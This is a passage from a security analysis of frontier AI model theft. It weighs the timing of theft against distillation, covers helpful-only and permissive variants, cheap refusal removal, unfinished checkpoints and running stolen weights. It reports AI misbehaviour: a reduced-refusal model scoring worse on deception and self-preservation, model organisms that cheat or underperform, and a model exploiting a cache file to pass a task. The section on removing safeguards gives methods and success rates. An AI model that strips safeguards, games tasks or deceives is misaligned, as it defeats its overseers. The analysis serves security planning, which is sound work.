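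A slow thief has even more reason to steal early. If t is five months and d is four, stealing a model on release day is pointless, because the thief would catch up sooner without stealing it. Stealing the same model six months before release would save five months.

Distillers can start work on a model only after its developer has had it for w months, a delay that a thief of unreleased models can avoid. The US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, claimed in September that because the Chinese distil American models, "they can never get ahead of us", according to AP's *China hits back at US claims of ‘malicious’ AI distillation*. He is partly right, but "never" is too strong, because a distilled model can sometimes beat the model it learned from. Lambert recalled that one of Anthropic's mid-sized Sonnet models once overtook its larger Opus model, and credited much of this to distillation from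 internal versions of Opus.

### Why the open-weight lag is a rough guide

The four-month lag measures how far behind the developers of open-weight models are for all reasons combined, not how long distillation takes. One of the main reasons is that they have less computing power. Epoch AI calculated that in 2025 Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on computing as MiniMax and Zhipu AI (the developer of Z.AI's models) combined. Developers of open-weight models also make their own discoveries, hire people from the leading companies, and work out from public information how those companies did things. They do much of this before a competitor's model is released. Moonshot, for example, must have done a good deal of the work on K3 before anyone outside Anthropic's circle could query a model of Fable's class.

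The lag is also measured from one public release to another. The follower presumably runs its own model internally for some weeks before releasing it, so it catches up a little earlier than the public dates suggest.

Other errors make the gap look too small. Along with its four-month estimate, Epoch AI reported an average gap of 8 points on its capability index. The frontier has been advancing by 14 to 15 points a year, so 8 points is six to seven months of progress. The two figures can both be right, since capability rises in jumps, but four months looks like the low end. *How far behind are open models* found that public tests understate the gap between open and closed models by almost a factor of two. CAISI (2026), the American testing institute, found that DeepSeek V4 was about two months behind the frontier on the tests DeepSeek had chosen to report, but about eight months behind on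 CAISI's set, which included unpublished tests.

Clark (2026), in *Import AI 465*, cited an estimate from the UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) that leading open-weight models were four to seven months behind in hacking, down from six to ten through most of 2025. Four to eight months therefore seems a reasonable range for d, although the right value depends on the thief. A state with few chips and no strong AI company could be years behind.

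### When early theft is worth less

The formula assumes that a rival can't begin to catch up until the model is released, but a rival working on the same methods may match the model sooner than the formula predicts. If it would match the unreleased model on its own k months after the theft, and k is less than w + d, stealing the model saves it only k − t months. OpenAI, for example, was reportedly finishing a model similar to Claude Mythos Preview less than two months after Anthropic's staff had first used Preview. If k was about three months for a company in OpenAI's position, stealing Preview at the start of its window would have saved two months, rather than the 6.5 that the formula gives for a window of 3.5 months and a lag of four.

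Weaker developers sometimes catch up this way too. Epoch AI notes that several companies built reasoning models within months of OpenAI's first one, o1, some with several times less computing power for training. A small team of academics came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's system for predicting protein structures, within seven months of its release, using limited public information. Knowing that something is possible may be enough to make others work harder on it, so a developer that advertises an unreleased model's results gives away a little of its lead.

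An unreleased model also loses most of its premium once any developer releases a comparable one, because rivals can distill the released model instead. UK AISI and CAISI reported that four publicly released closed models had already completed their simulated network attack, so by the summer of 2026 no single company had that ability to itself.

Restricted release can also end the window early if outputs leak through a partner. Anthropic named security research programmes among the routes that distillers most often exploited to set up fraudulent accounts, and organisations that do security research are the kind that get early access to a model like Mythos Preview. Epoch AI cites about 4 billion tokens as enough to distil R1's reasoning, which is 160,000 to 400,000 exchanges at Lambert's figure of 10,000 to 25,000 tokens each. A busy partner could plausibly generate that much in ordinary work.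 But a developer can watch 40 partners far more closely than millions of customers, and an outsider who gets in for a day or two would collect only a fraction of the tokens needed.

An unreleased model is worth little more to a thief than a released one if its release is near. A thief who takes a model two weeks before release and needs a month to run it will get it working two weeks after everyone else can buy access. The thief still gets the advantages of holding any released model's weights, including full output probabilities and freedom from the developer's controls, but hardly any head start.

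Release doesn't end the premium for every ability, however. Fable 5's safeguards divert hacking questions, so a rival has to catch up on that skill on its own whether or not the model is on sale. Stealing the weights before release rather than after therefore matters less to a thief interested in hacking than to one interested in, say, programming.

### Does distillation make developers hold models back?

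A developer could defend a model against distillation by never selling access to it. Epoch AI says distillation may not keep followers close behind the leaders, partly because leading companies could keep their most powerful models to themselves or selected customers. Lambert considered a milder version, in which developers offer models only inside their own products. He thought some companies might do this, but no leading laboratory would risk giving up its API soon.

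Anthropic's behaviour since then supports him. It began selling Fable 5 less than four months after accusing three companies of distilling Claude, and Fable 5.2 less than four months after Kratsios accused Moonshot of distilling Fable. No developer appears to have said publicly that it held a model back because of distillation, though a company might not disclose such a reason. These releases suggest that income from selling a model has so far outweighed the fear of copying.

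Developers withhold parts of a model's output. Lambert thinks fear of distillation is probably why Google quickly stopped showing users the full reasoning of its Gemini models. Developers also use internal-only models to generate training data for the models they sell. This lets them profit from a strong model without exposing it directly, but the released models learn some of its abilities, which rivals can then try to copy from their outputs.

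Developers can also sell access but quietly give suspected distillers worse outputs, for example with shallower reasoning, as the September advisory recommended. Researchers are working on ways to do this without making the answers wrong. In *Antidistillation is Cheap*, Ngo and Chattopadhyay (2026) changed the model's writing style when it received a malicious query. Student models learned less from these outputs, though most of the answers were still correct. In *Protecting Language Models Against Unauthorized Distillation through Trace Rewriting* (2026), the teacher model first produces good reasoning and then rewrites it to be less useful for training. Two small student models, with 4 and 8 billion parameters, did worse after learning from the rewritten versions. Simply telling the teacher to write poor training material left the student's accuracy within 3% of normal.

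Such defences would give developers less reason to withhold a model, but they depend on recognising a distiller among ordinary customers. The Next Web pointed out in *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* that any legitimate customer mistaken for a distiller gets worse answers without knowing it. It is also unclear how well methods tested on small student models would work against a company that can filter data from several teacher models.

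Either defence makes the weights more attractive to steal. Spoiling the outputs lengthens d, which raises the value of stolen weights both before and after release. Withholding the model lengthens w, so if a developer keeps a model back for an extra three months to stop rivals copying it, a thief could save up to three months more. If the developer never releases the model and nobody else sells anything as good, a rival can match it only by stealing it or doing all the work itself. A company that withholds a model for fear of distillation therefore needs to protect the weights better than if it had sold access.

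## Are versions without safeguards more dangerous to lose?

Losing a version of a model without safeguards is more dangerous than losing the released version, but often not by much, because a thief who has the released version's weights can usually remove its refusals cheaply. The difference is larger when the developer has deliberately increased a version's dangerous skills.

### The versions that developers keep

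Helpful-only models are common at frontier companies. According to Anthropic's *Risk Report* for February 2026, the company makes one for each production model it tests, because an ordinary model would refuse some tests of dangerous biology and Anthropic wants to know the worst that could happen if somebody stole the model or found a reliable way past its refusals. Staff also use helpful-only models to write training data for the company's misuse filters and to play users with dangerous knowledge in safety tests, but generally not for coding.

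A developer can make a helpful-only model by leaving refusals out of post-training, or by fine-tuning a finished model (training it a little more on a small, specialised dataset) until it stops refusing. Anthropic describes the reduced-refusal version of Claude Opus that it assessed in February as a lightly fine-tuned variant of a production model.

Developers also have snapshots from before safety training. These have no refusals to remove, but a thief would have to train them further to get much use from them.

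Some versions get extra training to show the worst a model could do. *Closing the AI Security Gap* notes that these versions matter most when a developer might publish a model's weights, since anyone who downloaded them could give the model the same training. Researchers also train "model organisms", which are models given bad behaviors so that those behaviors can be studied, such as cheating on tasks, pretending to share their developer's aims, or deliberately underperforming in tests.

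Developers make permissive versions for customers they have vetted. In April 2026 OpenAI announced GPT-5.4-Cyber, a model for vetted cyber defenders that it had fine-tuned to be better at hacking and less restricted. Three weeks later it announced GPT-5.5-Cyber, also for vetted defenders, which it trained mainly to refuse less in security work and did not intend to be much better at hacking than GPT-5.5. Anthropic's equivalent for national security work, Claude Gov, runs on classified cloud services for users with at least a Secret clearance. In February, Anthropic was not monitoring how they used it.

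No developer appears to have published a full count of its variants. In an appendix to its February report, Anthropic sorts its models into eight entries, most of which cover either a single well-known product or a whole category. It had not evaluated the alignment of two of the categories: small models for narrow jobs, and models fine-tuned by Anthropic or its customers. *Closing the AI Security Gap* infers that internal versions of Opus 4.6 fall under the public model's entry. The essay recommends that companies keep a detailed inventory and check every variant automatically, partly so that they can give the riskier ones stronger security. Otherwise, a small research team's version of a public model may never be evaluated.

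Inventories also go out of date quickly. Anthropic wrote in its February report that none of its internal models was more capable than Opus 4.6, but staff began using an early Mythos Preview on February 24. In August the company said it trains "many different exploratory versions" that it doesn't intend to release, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026). The company described one of them, Model 2, as somewhat more capable than Mythos 5, according to thezvi's *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026).

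### What Anthropic tested with a helpful-only Mythos Preview

Trials with human participants take a long time, so Anthropic ran its trials of Mythos Preview's biological and chemical risks on a helpful-only version made from an earlier snapshot. Automated tests suggested that this snapshot's dangerous abilities were comparable to the final model's. Somebody who stole the helpful-only version would therefore have got roughly the final model's knowledge of biology, without the refusals.

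In one exercise, more than a dozen experts explored how much the model could help someone develop a mass-casualty weapon. They rated its help from 0 to 4, and the median was 2, meaning that the model gave specific, usable information and saved an expert meaningful time. Two biology experts gave it 3, the score for help comparable to that of a knowledgeable specialist, and nobody gave it 4. The model was good at pulling together published research from several fields. It was poor at telling workable ideas from unworkable ones, tended to suggest complicated plans over simple ones, and stated guesses as confidently as established facts.

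Anthropic also ran a controlled trial in which biologists with PhDs, but no background in biological weapons or defence, had 16 hours to write a complete protocol for recovering a virus from synthetic DNA. Graders checked each protocol for 18 critical failures, any of which would make the procedure fail.

| Group | Size | Average critical failures (of 18) |
|---|---|---|
| Biologists with helpful-only Mythos Preview | 12 | 4.3 |
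| Helpful-only Mythos Preview working alone | 5 runs | 4.0 |
| Biologists with Opus 4.6 | 10 | 6.6 |
| Biologists with Opus 4.5 (earlier trial) | 10 | 5.6 |

The Mythos group also did significantly better than six biologists who had only the internet. But nobody produced a complete protocol, and the group's average number of failures was well above 1.8, the level below which Anthropic would have considered the result notable. Even with a perfect protocol, the difficult laboratory work would have remained.

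In another trial, ten biologists used the model to plan a biological catastrophe. Graders found no plan that was both likely to succeed and substantially helped by the model. Delaney and colleagues point out that Anthropic also used helpful-only versions to test how well the model could evade safeguards and run influence operations.

These trials show what the model could do for someone it did not refuse. They don't measure how much danger removing refusals adds, because no group used the ordinary Mythos Preview. The groups were also small. Biologists with Opus 4.5 made fewer critical errors than those with the newer Opus 4.6, perhaps because they could spread their 16 hours over four days instead of three. The results suggest that in April 2026 a stolen helpful-only Mythos Preview would have saved competent biologists time but would not have replaced the expertise they lacked.

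### Safeguards inside and outside the weights

A model's trained refusals are part of its weights, so a thief takes them too. The developer's other safeguards are separate from the weights file. Anthropic lists classifiers (models that screen conversations for dangerous content and can block it), later checks of stored conversations, vetting of customers who want exemptions from the classifiers, and payments to people who find ways around them.

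A lapse at Anthropic shows that some safeguards are separate from a model's weights and can be off without any change to them. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that the company's bioweapon classifiers did not run on its human feedback platforms from May 2025 to April 2026. Roughly 50,000 people had access to those platforms and generated about 133 million exchanges.

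Stealing a model's weights does not give the thief the safeguards that run outside the model, whether or not the developer has released it. Fable 5 and Mythos 5, for example, are the same underlying model with different safeguards around it, so a thief who stole the weights of the public product would also have the restricted one.

If an internal model has the same weights as the public model, it makes no difference to a thief that staff use it with the classifiers off. A helpful-only copy is more dangerous to lose only because its weights are different. If a developer relies mainly on classifiers to stop some kind of misuse and has trained few refusals into the model, stealing a helpful-only copy instead of the public model gives a thief even less of an advantage for that misuse.

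### How cheaply a thief can remove refusals

The main reason not to worry much about the theft of helpful-only copies is that a thief can make one from a stolen model with safeguards. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) says that anyone with a model's weights can fine-tune away its safeguards at minimal cost and effort. It adds that users sometimes weaken safeguards by accident when they fine-tune a model for another purpose.

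Abliteration removes a model's refusals by editing its weights directly, without fine-tuning. It needs a few hundred example prompts and a single graphics processor. In *Is Abliteration Getting Harder?*, Young (2026) tested this on five pairs of models with public weights, each pair made up of an older and a newer release. He edited the models with several methods, then counted how many of 972 harmful requests each model still refused.

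Young concluded that refusals had not become uniformly harder to remove from models with newer safety training. After attempts to remove refusals, the newer model in a pair refused anywhere from 26 percentage points less often than the older one to 37 points more often, depending on the pair and the method.

The study tested only models with between 4 and 32 billion parameters, far below frontier scale. Young also gave each method a fixed search budget, so a more persistent attacker might remove more refusals. Young used an automatic judge to identify refusals, and nobody had checked its accuracy on edited models against human judgements.

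Removing refusals from a frontier model would take more than one processor. But a thief needs enough hardware to run the stolen model anyway, and the cost of removing refusals would probably be small for a state that had spent millions of dollars to get the weights. Light fine-tuning was enough for Anthropic to turn a production model into one that hardly ever refused, although its staff know their models far better than a thief would.

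Removing refusals can also damage a model. The software in Young's study is designed to prevent this by limiting how much an edit changes the probabilities for the first token of an answer. Young found that a small change by this measure did not guarantee a small loss of ability.

A model that stops refusing does not necessarily become much more useful to an attacker. In one earlier experiment that Young cites, removing refusals raised a model's rate of unsafe compliance from 10% to 47%, but its score on a security task rose only from 0.46 to 0.50. In another, edited programming models agreed to put security flaws into code, but their size limited how often they succeeded. Removing refusals does not make a weak model capable, so it matters more for a frontier model, which may already have the dangerous skill.

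### What a ready-made version adds

Someone who steals a helpful-only model doesn't have to experiment with ways of removing refusals, or find out whether the attempt has damaged some ability that is hard to test. In the earlier calculation of months saved, this reduces t, the time a thief needs to get the stolen weights working. For a state with good engineers, this probably saves days or weeks. A criminal gang without them might save more, but would also find it harder to run a frontier model at all.

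If a thief published the weights of a helpful-only version, anyone with enough hardware could use the unrestricted model immediately. Safeguards in a release version would probably delay them only briefly, because one competent person could remove the refusals and share the result online, as many people already do with edited versions of open models.

The developer's own version may have flaws. Anthropic tested a reduced-refusal Claude Opus (the February report refers to it as both 4.5 and 4.6) and found that it made things up slightly more often than the ordinary model. It almost never refused outright, and the exceptions involved suicide methods and the handling of model weights.

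Helpful-only copies would become more valuable to thieves if developers found ways to make refusals hard to remove. Young describes several attempts. One form of training cut the success rate of an attack on a small Llama model from 53% to 10%. Another defence lets the attacker remove the refusals but then makes the model give false answers to most dangerous requests. A thief could avoid such defences by stealing a version made without them. Many of the defences are still unreliable, however. Direct editing of the weights succeeded 79% to 98% of the time against some defences designed to resist fine-tuning, compared with 99% against an undefended model.

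Losing a version without safeguards is more worrying when the developer has also added dangerous skills, because a thief could not gain those skills by removing refusals from the released model. Stealing GPT-5.5-Cyber would mostly save a thief the work of removing GPT-5.5's refusals. Stealing GPT-5.4-Cyber would also provide hacking skill that GPT-5.4 lacks and that the thief might not have the data or expertise to add. It is unclear how much skill OpenAI added, and a newer general model may soon surpass an older specialised one.

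Little public evidence exists about versions that developers train to show the worst case. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (Zhang, 2026), a master's project, cites OpenAI's tests of how well its open-weight model gpt-oss-120b would resist tampering. On a test of practical biological knowledge, the model scored 1.2 percentage points below OpenAI's leading closed model. This shows that an open model could come close to the frontier in a dangerous field, but not how much extra training could add to a model already at the frontier. A worst-case version of an unreleased frontier model could be the most dangerous file a laboratory has, or only slightly more dangerous than the standard model.

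### Models that may misbehave on their own

A stolen model can also harm the thief or bystanders by taking actions nobody asked for. Removing refusals seems to increase this risk a little. Anthropic's reduced-refusal Opus scored modestly worse than the ordinary model on measures of deception, self-preservation and intent to sabotage, though still within the very low range of other recent Claude models. Anthropic found no clear evidence that the reduced-refusal model was deliberately underperforming in tests. But the model was significantly more cooperative with instructions that described it as having already copied its weights out of the company, which is similar to the position a stolen model would be in.

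Training a model to refuse less in one area can make it refuse less in others. Claude Gov cooperated with some kinds of misuse that Anthropic had not meant to permit. Anthropic did not think this made the model more likely to cause harm on its own initiative, and saw little or no change in its tendency to deceive or sabotage.

The risk is greater with model organisms and with experimental versions that nobody has corrected or even examined. The Hugging Face break-in, which reportedly involved a misaligned model, harmed a company that had no part in the test.

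Anthropic had its own incidents with models running without cyber safeguards. It believes they would not have happened if the test environments had been cut off from the internet as intended, but says that Claude should also behave properly when other protections fail. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* reports that the company asked every organisation testing its pre-release models with reduced cyber safeguards to commit to a set of best practices. A thief would have made no such commitment, and might lack the equipment and knowledge to isolate the model properly.

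The developer's risk estimates therefore don't apply to a stolen copy. Anthropic judged the overall risk from misalignment in Mythos Preview to be "very low, but higher than for previous models", but it took into account its own protections as well as the model's behaviour.

A thief has little reason to steal a model organism on purpose, since a model that cheats or underperforms is a poor tool. But a thief who copies many files in a hurry may not know which version they have. They could use a model organism, believing it was the developer's best product, and find out only after it had done damage.

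### How the variants compare

The table below compares each variant with the stolen weights of the released version, not with the public product behind its filters. Developers don't publish how many copies of a model they keep, so the copy counts are estimates. A model on sale needs copies on many servers, and Anthropic sells Opus 4.6 directly and through three outside cloud services. Research versions need far fewer copies, which is one reason to agree with Delaney and colleagues that stealing an internal model is probably no easier than stealing a deployed one.

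| Variant | Extra danger over the released version | Copies likely to exist | Strength of the evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helpful-only model | Small: saves the thief from removing refusals and perhaps damaging the model | At least one version per major model, on a few internal systems | Strong that they exist; no direct comparison of the danger |
| Snapshot from before safety training | Usually none at first, because it needs more training to be useful | Many per training run | Strong that they exist; weak on the danger |
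| Version trained to show the worst case | Possibly large, but only in the chosen field | Few, perhaps kept only for the tests | Weak: little public testing, mostly of open models |
| Model organism | Little for deliberate misuse; more for accidents | Possibly many, of varying ability | Strong that they exist; weak on what a stolen one would do |
| Permissive version with added skill (GPT-5.4-Cyber) | Moderate for hacking, until newer models overtake it | Enough to serve vetted customers | Moderate: OpenAI describes the added skill, but its size is unclear |
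| Permissive version without much added skill (GPT-5.5-Cyber, Claude Gov) | Small: similar to a helpful-only model, but in fewer fields | Enough to serve vetted customers, including on classified networks for Claude Gov | Moderate: the developers' own descriptions, and some testing of Claude Gov |

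## What is an unfinished checkpoint worth?

An unfinished checkpoint is worth less than a finished model because the thief has to complete the training. How much less depends mainly on when the developer saved it. A copy from halfway through pre-training contains much of what the model will learn from text, but a thief without a capable AI team could do little with it. A copy from the middle of reinforcement learning may be useful immediately.

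### What a checkpoint contains

Training a frontier model takes weeks or months on thousands of chips, and some of the chips fail during that time. Developers save checkpoints so they can restart from a recent point instead of the beginning. According to *FastPersist* (2024), a checkpoint contains the weights, the optimiser's data, the current position in the training data and the learning rate schedule. The optimiser is the algorithm that adjusts the weights after each batch of text, and the learning rate controls the size of the adjustments.

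Most of a checkpoint file is optimiser data. Adam, the usual optimiser for large models, keeps two running averages for every weight to steady its adjustments. It also keeps a more precise copy of the weights, because tiny adjustments would be lost to rounding at 16-bit precision. *TierCheck* (2026) reports 2 bytes per parameter for the 16-bit weights and 12 for everything else.

| Part of the checkpoint | Bytes per parameter | Size for a trillion parameters |
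|---|---|---|
| 16-bit weights | 2 | 2 TB |
| Full-precision copy of the weights | 4 | 4 TB |
| Adam's two running averages | 8 | 8 TB |
| Total | 14 | 14 TB |

A thief who only wants to run the model needs only the 2 TB of weights. *DataStates-LLM* (2026) calls the optimiser data essential for resuming training, while *LLMTailor* (2026) says only that leaving it out can cause large spikes or noisy adjustments. The milder claim fits practice better, since companies often continue training published models from the weights alone. A thief who took only the weights would probably see some instability at the start of training but still be able to continue it.

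Some training runs produce new copies of the weights constantly. When Cursor, a company that makes programming software, trained its model Composer 2 with reinforcement learning, it uploaded the updated weights to shared cloud storage after every training step so that computing clusters in the United States and Europe could collect them, according to its *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026). It sent only the changes, which came to a few gigabytes for a model of about a trillion parameters. The changes are useless without a full copy to apply them to, but a developer who guards only the full copies could overlook them.

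### What a scaling law predicts for a halfway copy

A scaling law is a formula that predicts a model's loss from its size and its training data. Loss measures how badly the model predicts text: the lower the probability it gives to the tokens that actually come next, the higher the loss. The best-known scaling law comes from the 2022 Chinchilla study, in which Hoffmann and colleagues trained more than 400 models and fitted this formula to the results:

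L(N, D) = 1.69 + 406.4 / N^0.34 + 410.7 / D^0.28

N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. The first term is loss that no amount of training removes, the second shrinks as the model gets bigger, and the third shrinks as the model is trained on more text. The table applies the formula to a model with one trillion parameters and 20 trillion training tokens, the same ratio of 20 tokens per parameter that Hoffmann and colleagues used for Chinchilla.

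| Point in the run | Tokens seen | Loss due to limited size | Loss due to limited data | Predicted total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One tenth | 2 trillion | 0.034 | 0.148 | 1.87 |
| Halfway | 10 trillion | 0.034 | 0.094 | 1.82 |
| End | 20 trillion | 0.034 | 0.077 | 1.80 |

The second half of the run lowers the loss by less than 0.02. This means that the typical (geometric mean) probability the model assigns to the correct next token rises from about 16.2% to 16.5%. A copy taken halfway through the run therefore looks almost as good as the finished base model, though training it used half as much compute.

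That impression overstates the checkpoint's value, partly because small differences in loss can matter a great deal. By the same formula, a model with about 630 billion parameters, fully trained on 12.6 trillion tokens, would also reach a loss of 1.82. The gap of 0.02 is therefore as large as the gap between a trillion-parameter model and one about 63% of its size.

A better base also gains more from later training. Cursor gave a smaller model three different amounts of extra pre-training, then put each version through the same reinforcement learning. The versions with lower loss earned higher rewards. The test was small, but it suggests that a thief who starts from a worse base will end up with a worse model.

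Another problem is that the formula describes finished runs, in which the developer has gradually lowered the learning rate. A halfway copy comes from a run in which the rate is still high, so its real loss would be higher than 1.82. A high rate means larger adjustments to the model, which help it learn quickly but stop it from settling on the best values. *Training Dynamics of the Cooldown Stage in Warmup-Stable-Decay Learning Rate Scheduler* (2025) shows prediction errors falling sharply in the last 20% of training, when the rate comes down. *Scaling Laws and Compute-Optimal Training Beyond Fixed Training Durations* (2024) found a similar improvement in benchmark scores.

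However, a thief can lower the learning rate without finishing the run. Some developers hold the rate constant until the final stage, and training can resume smoothly from any point before then. Suppose the thief takes a checkpoint trained on 10 trillion tokens and adds a final stage that makes up 20% of the shortened run. That stage takes 2.5 trillion tokens, which is an eighth of the computing for the developer's full pre-training run. The formula then predicts a loss of 1.81.

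These hundredths are not reliable, because Hoffmann and colleagues fitted the formula to models with 70 million to 16 billion parameters and 5 to 500 billion training tokens. The model in the example has about 60 times as many parameters as the top of that range, and about 40 times as many training tokens. *Chinchilla Scaling* (Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues, 2024) also found that the fitting program had stopped too early and that the published values were too heavily rounded. Its corrected formula predicts 1.89 halfway and 1.88 at the end.

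The correction makes the halfway copy look slightly better, but it also changes the predicted final loss by more than four times the gap between the two copies. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) confirmed the study's advice on balancing model size and data, but that doesn't show that a trillion-parameter model's loss can be predicted to two decimal places.

### What published checkpoints show

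Several open projects, including Pythia, LLM360 and Ai2's OLMo family, publish checkpoints from throughout training, so outsiders can test what an unfinished model can do. *What do Language Models Learn and When?* (2026) uses checkpoints from all three to study when skills appear, though the largest model it studies has only 13 billion parameters.

*How2Everything* (2026) tested OLMo-2 checkpoints on how-to procedures, a practical skill that loss does not measure directly. The 7-billion-parameter version scored as follows.

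| Share of main pre-training completed | Score |
|---|---|
| 1% | 0.1 |
| 5% | 2.6 |
| 10% | 4.7 |
| 20% | 7.1 |
| 40% | 7.7 |
| 60% | 8.4 |
| 80% | 8.8 |
| 100% | 10.4 |

The model had reached about two-thirds of its final score after a fifth of the run, which is consistent with the fast early progress the scaling law predicts. But it gained more in the last fifth than in the previous two fifths combined, so a thief who copied the checkpoint 80% of the way through would have missed a disproportionate share of the improvement. All of these scores are low compared with the 43 scored by a finished Olmo 3 model with 32 billion parameters, so the small model may have levelled off early because it lacked the capacity to learn more.

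The smallest OLMo-2 model, with 1 billion parameters, improved much more suddenly. It scored 1.6 at the end of main pre-training and 6.4 after midtraining, a short stage on carefully chosen data. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes the same stage for the next generation. The 32-billion-parameter model's main run used 5.5 trillion tokens, while midtraining used 100 billion and took about a day and a half. A checkpoint can therefore be 98% of the way through pre-training and still lack some of the most useful material. Ai2 publishes its midtraining data, but a thief who took a secret model's weights would have to find a substitute for that model's data.

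The closest public equivalent of a half-trained copy of a large model is an early checkpoint of Trinity Large, which the American company Arcee AI published alongside the finished base model and a lightly post-trained version. *Trinity-Large-Base* gives the model's size as 398 billion parameters, about 13 billion of them active for each token. Arcee saved the early checkpoint after 10 trillion of the 17 trillion training tokens, before it lowered the learning rate and, as VentureBeat noted, before the stages of pre-training that usually introduce instructions. Researchers value the checkpoint because it is so raw, but somebody who wanted a working assistant would choose one of the other two versions for the same reason.

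Outsiders can do far more with a late copy. Cursor built Composer 2 from Kimi K2.5, a 1.04-trillion-parameter model whose weights Moonshot had published. Cursor added pre-training on code, then reinforcement learning on programming tasks. The model's score on Cursor's own test of real programming work rose from 36.0 to 61.3, between Claude Opus 4.6 (58.2) and GPT-5.4 (63.9). Its score on a public test of terminal work rose from 47.3 to 61.7.

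Composer 2 is good evidence that a company can finish another developer's model and bring it near the frontier in one field. But Kimi K2.5 was already a capable released model rather than a raw base model, and Cursor knows unusually well how programmers work. On a third test, which uses real software bugs, Composer 2 scored 73.7, barely above the 73.0 that Moonshot reported for K2.5.

### Three thefts compared

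The table compares what a thief would still have to supply after taking a copy at three points in training.

| Copy stolen | Computing | Data | Skill |
|---|---|---|---|
| Halfway through pre-training | An eighth to a half of the pre-training run, then all of post-training | Trillions of tokens of text, selected late-stage material and post-training data | Large-scale pre-training and post-training |
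| Finished base model | All of post-training, including experiments | Example answers, and tasks whose results software can check | Post-training research |
| Midway through reinforcement learning | None beyond running it, or the rest of the reinforcement learning to match the developer | None to use it; more tasks and test environments to improve it | Running the model, or keeping further training stable |

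The value of a finished base model is the most uncertain, because estimates of how much computing post-training takes vary enormously. *The Hidden Cost of Thinking* (Morrison, Smith and Strubell, 2026) measured the computing used to build Olmo 3. The shared base of the 32-billion-parameter model took about 1.12 million GPU-hours (hours of work by one graphics processor), including an early part of post-training. The remaining post-training for the reasoning version took about 97,000 GPU-hours, or 8% of the total.

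Those figures cover only the final runs. Morrison and colleagues found that, at every post-training stage, experiments and failed attempts used more than 91% of the computing. With these included, Olmo 3's post-training must have taken at least 1.3 million GPU-hours across all versions, more than the 1.05 million for the larger model's final pre-training run. A thief who steals a base model benefits from the developer's pre-training experiments but not from its post-training experiments. Published methods, including Ai2's, would spare the thief some of the post-training work.

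Cursor spent a much larger share on later training. Its *Introducing Composer 1.5* (2026) states that post-training used more computing than the base model's pre-training. The Decoder's *Cursor's Composer 2.5 matches Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 benchmarks* reports Cursor's claim that 85% of Composer 2.5's computing went into extra training and reinforcement learning. The remaining 15% was presumably Kimi K2.5's original training. Some of the 85% was extra pre-training.

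Neither case is a reliable guide to a secret frontier model. Ai2 had a modest budget, and Cursor concentrated on one skill and started from a base model that someone else had paid for. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) found that the best share of compute to devote to reinforcement learning rose from about 20% to 28% as models grew, but its largest model had only 680 million parameters. The share at the frontier is probably substantial and growing, so a stolen base model saves a thief a smaller part of the total work than it would have a few years ago.

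Post-training also adds much of a model's usefulness. On a standard set of mathematics problems, Ettinger and colleagues report 43.8% for the base version of Olmo 3 with 32 billion parameters and 96.2% for the later reasoning version. The two tests used different set-ups, so the gain is approximate. A thief with the base model would need to recreate that improvement, and could do so in part by distilling models already on sale. Distillation supplies the post-training data that a stolen base model lacks, so the two are more useful together than separately.

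A thief who takes a model midway through reinforcement learning avoids most of this work. Cursor found that Composer 2 improved steadily throughout this training, so an intermediate copy would have had part of the gain. Ai2 released an intermediate copy of its reasoning model after about five days of reinforcement learning, then continued the best run for another 21 days to produce Olmo 3.1.

Continuing the training is harder. Besides the chips that adjust the model's weights, the thief needs many chips to generate the model's attempts at tasks. Cursor also needed systems that could manage hundreds of thousands of isolated test environments. In one case, a slightly less exact method of dividing numbers made training break down after about a hundred steps.

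The thief would also have to notice if the model had learned to cheat. Cursor's *Introducing Composer 2.5* describes a task in which the model had to rebuild a deleted program feature. The model found a leftover cache file and recovered part of the answer from it instead of working out how the feature should behave. A copy stolen before the developer corrected such habits would still have them, and the thief might mistake them for skill.

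### What a series of checkpoints gives away

A single checkpoint shows how far training has progressed, while a series also shows part of how the developer trained the model. The saved schedules show how the developer changed the learning rate. A thief could also test successive checkpoints for sudden improvements, such as the small OLMo-2 model's jump during midtraining, to estimate when the developer introduced new data and which skills that data was meant to improve.

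This would help a rival plan its own runs, but it would leave out most of the method. The checkpoints record a position in the training data but don't include the data, the tasks and scoring rules for reinforcement learning, or the experiments that failed. The developer's code and research notes would reveal much more. Nobody appears to have measured how much of a secret training method an outsider could reconstruct from checkpoints alone, so a cautious developer should treat the theft of a series as a partial loss of its methods as well as the loss of a model.

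### How quickly a checkpoint loses value

A checkpoint loses value to a thief as the developer's run moves ahead of it. Suppose pre-training takes three months and somebody steals a copy halfway through. The developer needs another month and a half to finish, but a thief with half the computing power would need three months. The thief would have been better off waiting and stealing the finished base model.

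With the shortened run, however, the same thief would add only 2.5 trillion tokens while lowering the learning rate, which would take about three weeks. This would produce a slightly weaker base model three weeks before the developer's was ready. The thief would still have to do the post-training and could easily lose that lead in the process. Stealing an early copy therefore makes most sense for a thief who can finish training it quickly or who doubts there will be another chance.

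A finished base model keeps its value much longer than an unfinished checkpoint. According to SemiAnalysis, OpenAI built o1, o3 and the GPT-5 series on the same base model, GPT-4o, and relied on post-training for 18 months of improvement. OpenAI has not published a full account of how these models are related. If SemiAnalysis is right, somebody who stole that base model in 2024 would have had the base model of OpenAI's best model of August 2025, but not the later training that made it the best. Cursor used the same Kimi K2.5 checkpoint for Composer 2 and Composer 2.5 before starting work on a much larger model from scratch.

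Free open-weight models also limit what a stolen checkpoint is worth. In October 2026, Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reported that the best open-weight model trailed the closed frontier by six to seven months in hacking ability. If a thief needs longer than that to turn a checkpoint into a frontier-level hacking model, they could probably get the same ability with less work by downloading an open model available by then.

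## Can a thief run a stolen model without the developer's software?

A thief can run a stolen model without the developer's software, but needs enough chips and engineers who can rebuild the missing software. Model weights need an inference stack, the software and hardware that run a trained model and serve its answers. A strong laboratory would probably need days to get a model working if it had also stolen the developer's code, several weeks if it had only the weights, and one to three months if it also had to move the model to a different type of chip. These estimates are based on evidence from models whose weights are public, because nobody has publicly documented a thief running a secret frontier model.

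### What weights need in order to run

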